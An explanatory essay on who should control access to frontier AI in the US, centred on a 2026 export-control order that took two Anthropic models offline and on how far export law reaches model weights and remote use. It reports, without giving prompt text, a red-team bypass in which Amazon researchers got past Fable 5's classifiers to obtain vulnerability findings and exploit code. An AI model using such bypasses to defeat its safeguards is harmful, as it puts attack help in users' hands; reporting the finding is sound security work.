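# Statute or executive action: who should control access to frontier AI and set its security rules

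## What is being controlled, and the kinds of rule that can control it

Governing frontier artificial intelligence means deciding who may use the most capable general-purpose AI models and how the companies that build them must guard and test them. No single comprehensive federal law in the United States settles either matter, according to Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026). Instead there are state laws, presidential orders, voluntary agreements, and older statutes that Congress wrote for other purposes. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used one of those older statutes, on export controls, to bar foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, and Anthropic switched both off for every customer. Since then, people have argued over whether Congress should set such rules in a standing statute or leave them to the executive branch (the President and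 the agencies under him).

### Models, weights and remote access

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far. That is hard to define in law, so legislators have mostly used the amount of computation in training as a proxy. The *FRONTIER Act*, a U.S. House of Representatives bill from July 2026, defines a frontier model as a foundation model (one with broad training data, general output and many possible uses) trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including any used in later fine-tuning. California's statute, in the text on CounselStack, uses the same number. Developers can count operations, so they can know in advance whether a model will exceed the threshold. But the count doesn't measure danger, and as training methods improve, the same number of operations produces a more capable model.

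The executive branch has tried a different test. Under the White House's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the Director of the National Security Agency decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model", based on a classified test of its cyber capabilities. This is closer to what officials worry about, but outsiders cannot see where the line lies, and developers have to ask whether their models are covered.

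A developer's AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes them as parameters that scale the signals between a network's neurons and so determine how an input turns into an output. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model, change it and copy it again without contacting the developer. Some developers publish their weights ("open-weight" models). Others keep them secret and sell remote access, where customers send requests to the developer's servers, which run the model and return only the answer.

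A developer that sells remote access can log requests, close an account or withdraw the model from everyone, as Anthropic did. None of these measures works on weights that are already outside the developer's control. A control on weights therefore has to prevent the first leak, while officials can tighten or lift a control on remote access from one day to the next.

Export lawyers also use "remote access" to mean renting the computing power of chips in another company's data centre, as in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A customer with remote access to enough chips can build its own model instead of just getting answers from someone else's.

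### Access controls, security rules and jailbreaks

An access control is a rule on who may use or hold a model, for what purpose and through what channel. The June letter to Anthropic is a blunt example. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank, quotes the letter's central demand, to suspend access "by any foreign national, whether inside or outside of the United States". This covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

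A security rule sets how a developer must protect, test and monitor a model, including inside the company. The FRONTIER Act, for example, would require a large developer to publish and comply with a safety framework that covers, among other things, how it secures unpublished weights against unauthorised modification or transfer. Few people dispute this kind of duty in principle. CSIS compared nine state, international and industry frameworks and found security measures in all except Anthropic's proposal.

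Rules on access and rules on security are separate. A company could restrict a model to ten vetted customers but store the weights carelessly, or it could guard the weights well and sell remote access to anyone. RUSI further separates access by governments that want to assess a model, by independent evaluators who test its safety, and by cybersecurity defenders who use it to find holes in their own systems. Developers were deciding who could use their models long before any official did. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019, and both OpenAI and Anthropic now run graded access for security researchers. Government now takes part in these decisions too. Under the June executive order, developers may volunteer to show a covered model to the government for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" get it, and to choose those partners together with officials.

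A safeguard is a measure that keeps a model from giving help its developer has ruled out. It may be training that leads the model to refuse, a filter on requests and answers, or account monitoring. A jailbreak is a way of wording requests so that the model gives that help anyway. The user does this through ordinary remote access and doesn't have to steal anything.

Jailbreaks blur the distinction between access and security. With a jailbreak, a customer permitted to use the safeguarded version of a model gets, in effect, some of the unsafeguarded one. An official who learns of this can demand a better safeguard, which is a security rule, or remove customers, which is an access control. According to RUSI, a disagreement over a perceived jailbreak was part of the justification for the June letter, and the Commerce Department removed customers.

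### The ladder of legal instruments

American officials can put either kind of rule into any of six legal forms. The table runs from the most durable to the least.

| Instrument | Who makes it | How fast | Who can undo it | Who can challenge it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Congress, with the President's signature or over his veto | Usually months to years | Congress, by another statute; courts, if it breaches the Constitution | Anyone it concretely injures, on constitutional grounds |
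| Regulation after notice and comment | An agency, using power from Congress | Often a year or more | The agency, by a new rulemaking; Congress; courts | Anyone it injures, for exceeding the statute, faulty procedure or poor reasoning |
| Interim rule | The same agency | Binding on publication, with comments afterwards | The agency, by another rule; Congress; courts | The same people, who can usually also attack the decision to skip prior comment |
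| Executive order | The President | As soon as he signs | The President or any successor; in most cases Congress; courts | Someone it injures, often only once an agency has acted on it |
| Agency letter to one company | An official, under a statute or regulation | Hours or days | The agency, by another letter; courts | In practice the recipient; its customers seldom |
| Voluntary agreement | Government and company together | Days to months | Either side, by walking away | Almost nobody, since there is usually no legal duty to enforce |

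The last column needs to be read with caution because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), the statute behind the June letter, exempts most action under it from the usual federal notice-and-comment requirements and route to judicial review. A company that objects to an export rule or letter can mostly argue only that officials violated the Constitution or went beyond the statute altogether.

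Statutes are slow to pass, including those on AI. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the bill's introduction and its referral to two House committees, both on 23 July. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 1 December its Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, was reworking the text and might go ahead without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte. Unpassed bills lapse when a Congress ends in early January, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress, which will have Democratic majorities in both chambers. In *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), the Associated Press expects those majorities to struggle, partly because legislation, unlike the technology, moves in increments.

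Legislation takes longer, but Congress can do things a president cannot. In September 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) points out that the order changes no statute and places no obligation on private parties, and that only Congress can alter the legal definition. The same limit applies to preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) covers a year of objections by Alan Butler, who heads the privacy group EPIC, to attempts at preemption by order, framework and agency statement. Butler argues that the president has no authority to eliminate state laws. An agency can sometimes displace them by regulation, but only if Congress has given it the power to do so.

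Notice and comment means that an agency publishes a draft rule, takes written comments from the public, answers the significant ones and then issues the final text. With an interim rule, the agency issues the rule first and takes comments afterwards. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, issued one in November 2026 on remote access to chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that BIS filed the rule for public inspection on 16 November, that it took effect on 19 November, and that comments run until 19 January 2027. Data centres that already supply significant computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries have 90 days from the effective date to obtain a licence. That deadline falls about four weeks after comments close, so most of them will have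 to comply with the rule as written, even if they object to it in their comments.

The same rule repealed an interim rule from January 2025, in which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had placed an export control on the weights of certain advanced models. The control did not cover open-weight models, as the law firm King & Spalding noted, or closed models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. In May 2025, under a new president, BIS announced that it would not enforce the interim rule. It then took eighteen months to repeal it, and BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) confirms that the agency never enforced it. A rule on the third rung of the ladder is therefore less secure than it looks, because an agency can stop enforcing it with an announcement, even though repealing it takes a new rule.

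A rule's durability is also a poor predictor of its force. The executive order of 2 June set deadlines for agencies, offered developers a voluntary framework, expressly ruled out mandatory licensing under that framework and created no right that anyone could enforce in court. Ten days later, a letter to one company, a less durable instrument than an order, took two products off the market.

Voluntary agreements are the weakest kind of rule, but much of the present system relies on them. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing office, examines models before release under agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to CSIS. In September 2026 the heads of six technology companies signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls and audits. Arnold & Porter thinks such promises can over time become a standard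 of reasonable conduct, even for companies that never signed. That is plausible, but it depends on a court or regulator choosing to treat them that way.

### Delegation

Hardly any real proposal relies on statute alone or executive action alone. Congress almost never writes a complete rule for a technical subject. Instead, it gives an agency power to fill in the details within limits, which lawyers call delegation. When the executive branch takes action that binds a private company, it usually claims some delegation as its basis.

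The FRONTIER Act is an example of the statutory approach. Congress would set the thresholds, and a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would use notice and comment to set the minimum content of safety frameworks and license the private organisations that assess the biggest developers. Some of this delegation is narrow. The Under Secretary could raise the 10^26 threshold, on stated criteria and with a published review at least every two years, but could not lower it. This is odd, since the criteria include gains in algorithmic efficiency, which could make smaller training runs dangerous, and Congress would have to act again to cover those runs. Other parts leave wide discretion. The assessors would judge whether a developer's mitigation is adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of the probability and size of each, and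 competent people could apply that test to the same model and reach opposite conclusions.

Congress could delegate more narrowly. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a bill that would let the Secretary of Energy propose a new definition of the systems it covers, but the definition would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution. The definition could therefore change only as fast as Congress acts.

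The November chip rule shows how statute, regulation and executive action can overlap. BIS issued the rule as a regulation under a statute, ECRA. Under the rule, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains, BIS may impose a licence requirement by informing a particular party that its items pose an unacceptable risk. A letter of that kind would ordinarily be called executive action, but it would rest on both a regulation and an act of Congress.

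It is unclear whether the 2018 statute reaches that far. BIS had previously advised that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity, because the provider ships nothing to the user. It had also supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently on the premise that it needed new authority. WilmerHale therefore reads the November rule as an apparent expansion of BIS's power under the statute. Vague delegations encourage such expansions, but they are also harder to defend in court since the Supreme Court held in *Loper Bright* (2024) that judges should not defer to an agency's reading merely because a statute is ambiguous. Judges nonetheless remain reluctant to second-guess officials on national security.

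So it is more useful to ask how precisely Congress has described the power and what procedure binds the officials who use it, including whether they must publish criteria, give reasons, stop after a fixed time, hear an appeal or report to anyone. RUSI compares the European Union's AI Office, which can require access to a general-purpose model under Articles 91 and 92 of the EU AI Act, with the US government, which can receive access to one under the June order. In both cases an executive body inspects a private company's product. The European power is compulsory and the American arrangement is voluntary, but a company subject to the European power can read the conditions in a published law, while the American threshold is classified.

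Four positions on these questions have serious defenders. Supporters of executive action hold that only the President and his agencies can act as fast as the models develop and with the classified knowledge the decisions require. Supporters of a standing statute want Congress to fix in advance who may restrict a model, under what test and for how long, so that the rules do not change with each administration or each dispute with a company. Reformers of export control would leave the delegated power where it is but require published criteria, written reasons and reports to Congress when it is used. Others oppose any federal power to hold back a model, whichever branch writes the rule.

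## The June 2026 order against two Anthropic models

Anthropic released two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on Tuesday 9 June 2026, and by Friday night it had withdrawn both from every customer. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic's account of the episode, the two are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests or answers that look like hacking. An older model, Opus 4.8, answers the blocked requests instead. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that use such models to find and fix security flaws in software.

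Mythos 5 is easy to confuse with Mythos Preview, an earlier model that Anthropic released in April to twelve Glasswing partners and then to about forty more companies. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) and much of the press call the April model simply "Mythos". The distinction matters because some of the government's complaints concern who had access to the April model, and Mythos 5 had been released only three days before the order.

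### The bypass and the letter of 12 June

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way of prompting Fable 5 that led it to identify several software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon told Anthropic promptly. According to Herrera and Nolan, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on Thursday 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to take it to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day, adding that the hacking abilities of other companies' models worried him too. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies, which it does not name, also called senior officials that evening and the next morning. Amazon would not discuss its conversations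 with governments, so its role was at first known only from the press. Anthropic's account of 30 June confirms that Amazon's researchers found the bypass.

On Friday officials telephoned Anthropic and told it to fix the bypass or take the models off the market. An Anthropic source told Axios that officials called at 1 p.m. Eastern time, gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models, and cited a national security threat without describing it. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the written order arrived at 5:21 p.m., which would be almost three hours after the telephone deadline. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had switched both models off by about 10 p.m.

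The order was an "is-informed" letter, a notice to a single company that specified exports now need a licence. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, signed it himself. The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, a Bloomberg report based on a copy of the letter, quotes the requirement that Anthropic apply, until further notice, for an individual licence before any export, re-export or transfer of "the Mythos or Fable models" to any destination, or to any foreign person anywhere. On its own, that phrase might also cover Mythos Preview. Anthropic took it to mean the two June models and told customers that access to all its other models would continue.

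Press reports differ on whether Lutnick gave a reason. Bloomberg reported that he gave no basis for the restrictions, while Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report, says he cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. The legal grounds probably explain the difference. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that one of the two provisions Lutnick invoked allows a licence requirement where there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence. So he named the kind of risk the regulation requires but gave no facts to show that it existed, and Anthropic had to infer that the bypass was the cause. Lawyers soon questioned whether either provision covers remote use of a model.

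The ban on foreign nationals became a shutdown for everyone because of how export law defines an export. Releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country, which lawyers call a deemed export. Blocking connections from abroad would not have been enough, since a customer in Ohio might be an Indian citizen. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time and no time to build one. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, points out that cutting off the company's own foreign employees could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

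Officials have not said whether they expected a total shutdown when they wrote the letter. But they had asked for a shutdown by telephone that afternoon, and the letter led to one within five hours.

Anthropic complied but objected to recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users over a narrow bypass. It argued that applying the same standard to every developer would essentially halt new releases. It did not object to the government having the power to block an unsafe model, as long as a statute set out a transparent process for using that power.

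### What the two sides dispute

David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who now co-chairs the President's council of science advisers, gave the government's version in a post on X on 13 June. He wrote that the administration had acted reluctantly after Amodei refused to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). People close to Anthropic and unnamed officials made further claims.

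The parties agree that Amazon's researchers got past a safeguard, that officials asked Anthropic to act and later sent the letter, and that Anthropic withdrew the models only after the letter came. The table lists the main disagreements.

| Question | Government side | Anthropic side |
|---|---|---|
| How much warning did Anthropic get? | Hours of talks early on Friday | A call at 1 p.m. with a 90-minute deadline |
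| Did it refuse to act? | Yes: its chief executive, Dario Amodei, declined to fix the bypass or withdraw the model | Officials gave no details, and the company explained why the bypass was minor |
| How serious was the bypass? | It could make a cyberweapon usable | Weaker models on public sale can do the same things |
| Had officials accepted the release? | No answer on record in these accounts | They tested Fable 5 beforehand and raised no objection |
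| Did access from China play a part? | Yes, according to a person familiar with the matter | Officials did not raise it when they discussed the bypass |

The two accounts of the alleged refusal are closer than they sound. Anthropic kept Fable 5 on sale past the deadline because it thought the threat was overstated, and an official could fairly call that a refusal. But no one could have trained and tested a new safeguard against the bypass in 90 minutes, so in practice the company could meet the deadline only by withdrawing the model. It announced an improved classifier on 30 June, eighteen days later, though some of that time was spent on negotiation.

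The officials' statements are also hard to reconcile. Sacks says Amodei turned down a direct request, while anonymous officials told reporters that he did not make himself available when the White House called. Anthropic replied that he was on the phone to the administration within an hour and fifteen minutes (Fortune, 2026). The two official claims could both be true at different times that day, but neither is supported by a call log. In *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, Lawrence (2026) reports a senior official's view that the company's reaction to the concerns led to the controls. If so, officials were responding to Anthropic's attitude as well as to a technical finding.

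Most of the evidence on how serious the bypass was supports Anthropic. The company gave other models the tasks in Amazon's report. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model the company tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read the Amazon report and told Axios that the government's response seemed well out of line with what the report contained. In her view, the model was doing what defenders need it to do.

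On 14 June a group of security professionals sent an open letter to Lutnick and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former head of security, organised it. Reuters counted more than 80 signatories, including security leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, and SC Media put the number above 100. The signatories asked for an end to the restrictions and argued, like Anthropic, that other models could reproduce what Fable 5 had done. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) reports that Stamos also said only Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview could turn a proof of concept into a fully autonomous attack. He added that nobody could give Fable 5 the entire Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and have it find all the security bugs, and that Amazon did not claim to be able to do this.

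Most of this evidence came through Anthropic. The company ran the comparison tests itself and gave Moussouris the report. It also says that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, examined both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This is Anthropic's summary of their findings, but misreporting them would have been risky, since the department had imposed the order and was lifting it that same day.

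The government also has a reasonable argument. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model, so only the safeguards keep the public from using abilities that Anthropic itself considered too dangerous for general release. On Thursday evening officials learned of one way past those safeguards and could not tell whether the same method would reach further. That might justify a short pause for testing. It doesn't explain why they told Anthropic so little, since the company was best placed to find out how far the method reached.

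The claim that officials accepted the release in advance is weaker than it first appears, because press accounts differ. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its deployment. A source told Axios only that Anthropic had notified the government several times and that the government had not objected. Not objecting is different from approving, and no federal law required Anthropic to seek approval. Still, in both accounts the government had known for some time that the release was coming and did not move to stop it until three days afterwards.

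Chinese access is the hardest question to settle, and it mostly concerns the April model. Herrera and Nolan, citing the Washington Post, report that Anthropic gave the government a list of 111 trusted organisations, many of them abroad, that were to get Mythos, and the administration approved it. Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said that it quickly cut off a global telecommunications company when the government asked. According to Tom's Hardware, outsiders also got into the restricted model in April, using information from a data breach. If the Post is right, the National Security Agency was already pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

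This history explains the letter better than the bypass does. Lutnick's stated concern was diversion to foreign military intelligence, and a loosely managed list of foreign users is a more obvious route for that than a bypass that gets Fable 5 to find a few bugs. The bypass may therefore have triggered controls that part of the government already wanted. But Sacks cited only the bypass in his public account, and he denied any link with the administration's earlier disputes with Anthropic, which had led the Pentagon to label the company a supply-chain risk. Without the internal record, outsiders can't tell how much weight officials gave to each concern.

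### The exemption of 26 June and the lifting on 30 June

Anthropic's technical staff met officials, including Cairncross, at the Commerce Department on Monday 15 June. By Tuesday the two sides were at an impasse, according to Herrera and Nolan. Press accounts said officials insisted on safeguards that no one could bypass. Many specialists say no developer can build such safeguards. Meanwhile, a customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order set aside.

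Lutnick eased the order in a second letter on Friday 26 June. The letter ended the licence requirement for Mythos 5 when the recipient was an organisation listed in an annex, a foreign employee of one of those organisations, or a foreign employee of Anthropic. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) puts the list at more than 100 American institutions, including major companies and government agencies. The letter did not exempt Fable 5.

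So Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, came back first, while Fable 5 stayed off. That makes more sense if the government had decided to control the users than if the bypass itself was the problem, because it could vet a hundred institutions but not the public. Under the letter's wording, Anthropic's foreign staff could now work with Mythos 5 but still needed a licence for Fable 5, whose safeguard they were supposed to repair. It is unclear how much this mattered in practice, since the two share one underlying model.

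Lutnick wrote that his department had evaluated "diversion risks" and that appropriate safeguards were now in place, but he did not explain what had changed. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) notes that he reserved the right to adjust the licence requirements if circumstances changed and to alter the list of approved organisations "at any time". He also wrote that Anthropic had committed to working with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", but did not elaborate. An organisation left off the list could not learn from this how to get on it.

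The Commerce Department dropped the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to a set of security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Fable 5 came back for users worldwide on 1 July, nineteen days after the shutdown.

The technical part of the settlement was a new classifier. Anthropic says it blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases, and that what gets through is not detailed enough to help an attacker. The classifier also blocks more of programmers' harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. If officials did insist on safeguards that nobody could bypass, they accepted much less, because the classifier blocks one known technique and Anthropic still says perfect resistance is probably impossible.

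Anthropic also published four undertakings:

- For models that materially advance abilities relevant to national security, it will give government partners expanded early access to the models and their safeguards, and lend staff to help with the testing.
- It will investigate significant bypasses and patterns of misuse quickly, notify officials, let them test the new safeguards it builds in response, and show them its threat reports before publication.
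- It will set up teams for joint research with the government and provide computing power for it.
- It will work with officials and competitors towards a common voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

The four promises are loosely worded. Anthropic offers a "significant" share of computing power but gives no figure. None of the promises includes a penalty or gives the government a right to block a release. Anthropic describes them as a mixture of existing work and new proposals, so it is unclear how many Lutnick had set as conditions and how many the company would have offered anyway.

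The dispute arose partly because the two sides had no agreed measure of how serious a bypass is, and Anthropic proposed one alongside the undertakings. It is drafting the measure with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The measure would score a bypass on four points: how much it lets a user do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. On Anthropic's own test results, Amazon's bypass would score low on the first. A company whose product was the subject of this dispute is therefore helping to design the measure for judging the next one, though that doesn't make the measure wrong. Officials have no obligation to use it.

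Ending the licence requirement did not fully return control over Mythos 5 to Anthropic. That day, the company wrote that it was still coordinating with the government to extend access to its other Glasswing partners, at home and abroad. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the outcome a fragile truce.

### The staged release of GPT-5.6

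OpenAI released its next model, GPT-5.6, on 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter, but only to a short list of partners that the government had approved. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) also reports that the government had asked for this limit. In an announcement that Mondaq quotes without naming the company, the developer said it had previewed the model's abilities to officials and, at their request, was starting with a "small group of trusted partners whose participation has been shared with the government". It called this a short-term step and the best path to wider availability within weeks, while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process for later models. According to Axios, OpenAI also said that such government reviews were not sustainable. In July, officials cleared GPT-5.6 for broad release.

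The arrangement resembled the voluntary framework in the President's order of 2 June. But agencies had until August to set up the formal process for assessing models, so OpenAI went through a review before there were rules for it.

It is hard to judge how voluntary OpenAI's staged release was. Two weeks earlier, a competitor had lost two products within hours of turning down an informal request. An administration official had also told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would need to go through the administration, and that existing models from other companies were below that level. Another person described the result to Axios as "a de-facto licensing regime". OpenAI may have preferred a staged release anyway, as it had with GPT-2.

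In one respect, OpenAI's customers were in a weaker position than Anthropic's. The Anthropic customer with employees in Canada had a signed order to challenge in court. According to public accounts, OpenAI accepted a request about GPT-5.6, so an excluded customer had no comparable order to challenge.

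## How far existing export-control law reaches an AI model

Legion LegalTech, the Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, argued in its lawsuit that the Commerce Department had no statutory authority for the June letter, according to a Mondaq article by the law firm Mayer Brown. The argument has some force. Congress wrote export-control law for things that one person sends or shows to another, and a customer of Fable 5 can neither get a copy of the model nor inspect its internals. But the law gives officials broad discretion, and whether they had authority for the letter depends on which provision they rely on and what they think Anthropic was exporting.

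### From the statute to a licence requirement

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) is the permanent authority for the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which set out the detailed rules, as Akin Gump's *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls* (2018) explains. For most of the two decades before ECRA, presidents kept the regulations in force through emergency orders because Congress had let an earlier statute lapse.

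ECRA gives the President two kinds of power (50 U.S.C. § 4812). He controls the export, re-export and in-country transfer of items under US jurisdiction. (A re-export goes from one foreign country to another, and an in-country transfer changes the user or the use within one foreign country.) He also controls what Americans do, wherever they are, in relation to six subjects: nuclear explosives, missiles, chemical or biological weapons, plants for making chemical-weapon precursors, foreign maritime nuclear projects, and foreign military, security or intelligence services. Nothing in section 4812 lets officials stop an American company from selling its product to an American in the United States, and the June letter covered only foreign persons.

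An "item" can be a commodity, software or technology. Broadly, an item is "subject to the EAR" if it is in the United States, originated there, or was made abroad with enough American content or with certain American technology. Published information and software mostly fall outside the EAR, so the regulations barely apply to open-weight models. Unpublished weights on a server in California are subject to the EAR, but most items subject to the EAR can be exported to most countries without a licence.

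BIS can require a licence in three ways. It can put an item on the Commerce Control List, where each entry has a code and the need for a licence depends on the destination. It can write a rule about end uses or end users, which applies when the exporter knows that an item is going to, for example, a Chinese military intelligence unit. Or it can send a particular company an is-informed letter, which is based on an official's view that there is an unacceptable risk and applies whatever the company knows. Wilfully ignoring the letter is a crime punishable by up to twenty years in prison.

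The deemed-export rule extends these controls to foreign persons inside the United States. BIS's *Export* defines exports to include shipments and transmissions out of the country, as well as the release of technology or source code, "but not object code", to a foreign person within it. Source code is a program as programmers write it, and object code is the version that a machine runs. Under BIS's *Release*, a release happens when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals technology or source code, or when someone passes either on in speech or writing. The release counts as an export to the person's country of citizenship, according to *Deemed Export*, a page from SLAC, the accelerator laboratory at Stanford.

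"Foreign person" is narrower than "foreign national". It excludes permanent residents and protected people such as refugees, according to the University of Pittsburgh's compliance guide, *EXPORT (EAR 734.2(B)(1) AND ITAR 120.17)*. Anthropic told the public that Lutnick's letter barred any foreign national, but the letter used "foreign person". If he meant the term in its legal sense, the company's green-card holders could have kept working.

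### The two grounds in the June letter

One of the two provisions Lutnick cited was section 4817(b)(1) of Title 50, a part of ECRA on emerging and foundational technologies. It lets the Secretary of Commerce impose interim controls, and Congress gave the is-informed letter as an example of one. The letter was therefore a sound choice of instrument, but the limits on what it can cover pose a difficulty.

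The controls in U.S. Code section 4817 apply to technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)". That subsection sets up a process for several departments to identify technologies essential to national security. They must consider how far foreign countries have developed the technology, how controls would affect its development in the United States, and whether controls would work. The process must also "include a notice and comment period". Commerce does not appear to have completed this process for frontier models. It came closest in November 2018, when its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) asked for comments on a list of broad technology categories that included AI.

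Congress wrote "identified", in the past tense, which suggests that officials must finish the public process before imposing an interim control. The government can reply that "interim" would mean little if a slow process had to come first. That is a fair point about purpose, but an interim control can still be useful between the identification of a technology and a full regulation. ECRA's general exemption from notice-and-comment law does not help the government either, because the requirement here is in ECRA itself.

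The letter also fits poorly with other parts of the section. When setting the level of control, the Secretary must take account of lists of restricted countries and of likely end uses and end users, yet the letter required the same licence for Canada as for China. He also "may not control" any technology described in section 1702(b), which protects information and informational materials such as publications, films and news feeds. Nobody has tested in court whether that protection covers a model's answers. ECRA defines "technology" as, roughly, information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item. Mayer Brown points out on Mondaq that the letter never names the item that Fable 5 or Mythos 5 would be necessary to develop, produce or use.

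Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, distinguishes controls on models that add to what an adversary can already do from controls on any model with a sensitive capability, whatever else is available. He thinks officials are choosing between these implicitly, case by case. But Congress partly made the choice for them in section 4817, which requires them to consider foreign development. If a Chinese model can find the same vulnerabilities, as Anthropic's tests suggested, officials using this section would at least have to consider that.

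The other ground was section 744.22(b) of the EAR, on military intelligence. BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* lets the agency send a letter when it sees an "unacceptable risk" that exports will serve a military-intelligence end use or end user, directly or through diversion. The rule names Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela, and the countries in two embargo groups. The end user must be an intelligence or reconnaissance body of the armed forces, such as Russia's GRU or the Intelligence Bureau of China's Joint Staff Department. Another section covers civilian intelligence services. The end-use definition covers only work on munitions and similar military items.

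A model that finds software vulnerabilities would clearly interest the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, and Mayer Brown accepts that the public record gives some factual basis for finding a risk. The word "diversion" also helps the government, because it lets the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restrict a buyer who seems harmless but might pass the item on. A customer can pass on access to a model by sharing a password, which is easier than passing on a shipment of chips.

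The letter's scale is a problem because the regulation refers to "specific exports", while the letter covered every export of the two models to every foreign person in the world. Mayer Brown calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds unprecedented. The government could argue that the letter was specific about the models, if not the recipients, and that an online account has no fixed location. This is arguable for anonymous users abroad, but much harder to accept for a Canadian engineer whom Anthropic had already vetted and employed.

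Lutnick's letter invited Anthropic to apply for licences, but BIS reviews applications under section 744.22 with a presumption of denial, so the licence requirement came close to a ban.

### Weights, outputs or remote use

Both grounds require an export. Rozenshtein lists three things the government might consider the export: the weights, certain dangerous outputs, or any use of the running model. The table applies each possibility to a foreign employee in California who can open the weights, a foreign customer in Toronto, and a foreign student in Ohio with an ordinary account.

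| What counts as the export | Employee with the weights | Customer in Toronto | Student in Ohio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weights | Probably yes, if weights are "technology" | No, they stay on the server | No, for the same reason |
| Particular outputs | Only when an output is itself controlled technology or source code | Same test | Same test, as a deemed export |
| Remote use | Hard to call a release unless it reveals technology or source code | Only if BIS abandons its earlier advice | Doubtful even then |

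Rozenshtein considers the weights the clearest fit, and BIS has listed some of them before. Its unenforced AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 created entry 4E091 for them, with the "E" marking them as technology. The classification matters because if weights were object code instead, showing them to a foreign engineer in California would not be a deemed export. The object-code view has some merit, since weights are numbers that a computer runs and no human can usefully read.

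The entry was still on the list in June 2026, but Commerce had publicly disowned it and used other provisions instead. Morrison Foerster reports that the interim rule of November 2026 removed the entry. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that a companion rule extending the control to certain weights produced abroad was also removed. So no list entry now names model weights. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could use 0Y521, a holding category for items it has yet to classify, to publish technical thresholds that every developer could read.

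A control on weights would restrict the foreign staff of AI companies, not ordinary customers. Rozenshtein warns that over time this would make it very hard for these companies to secure the talent they depend on.

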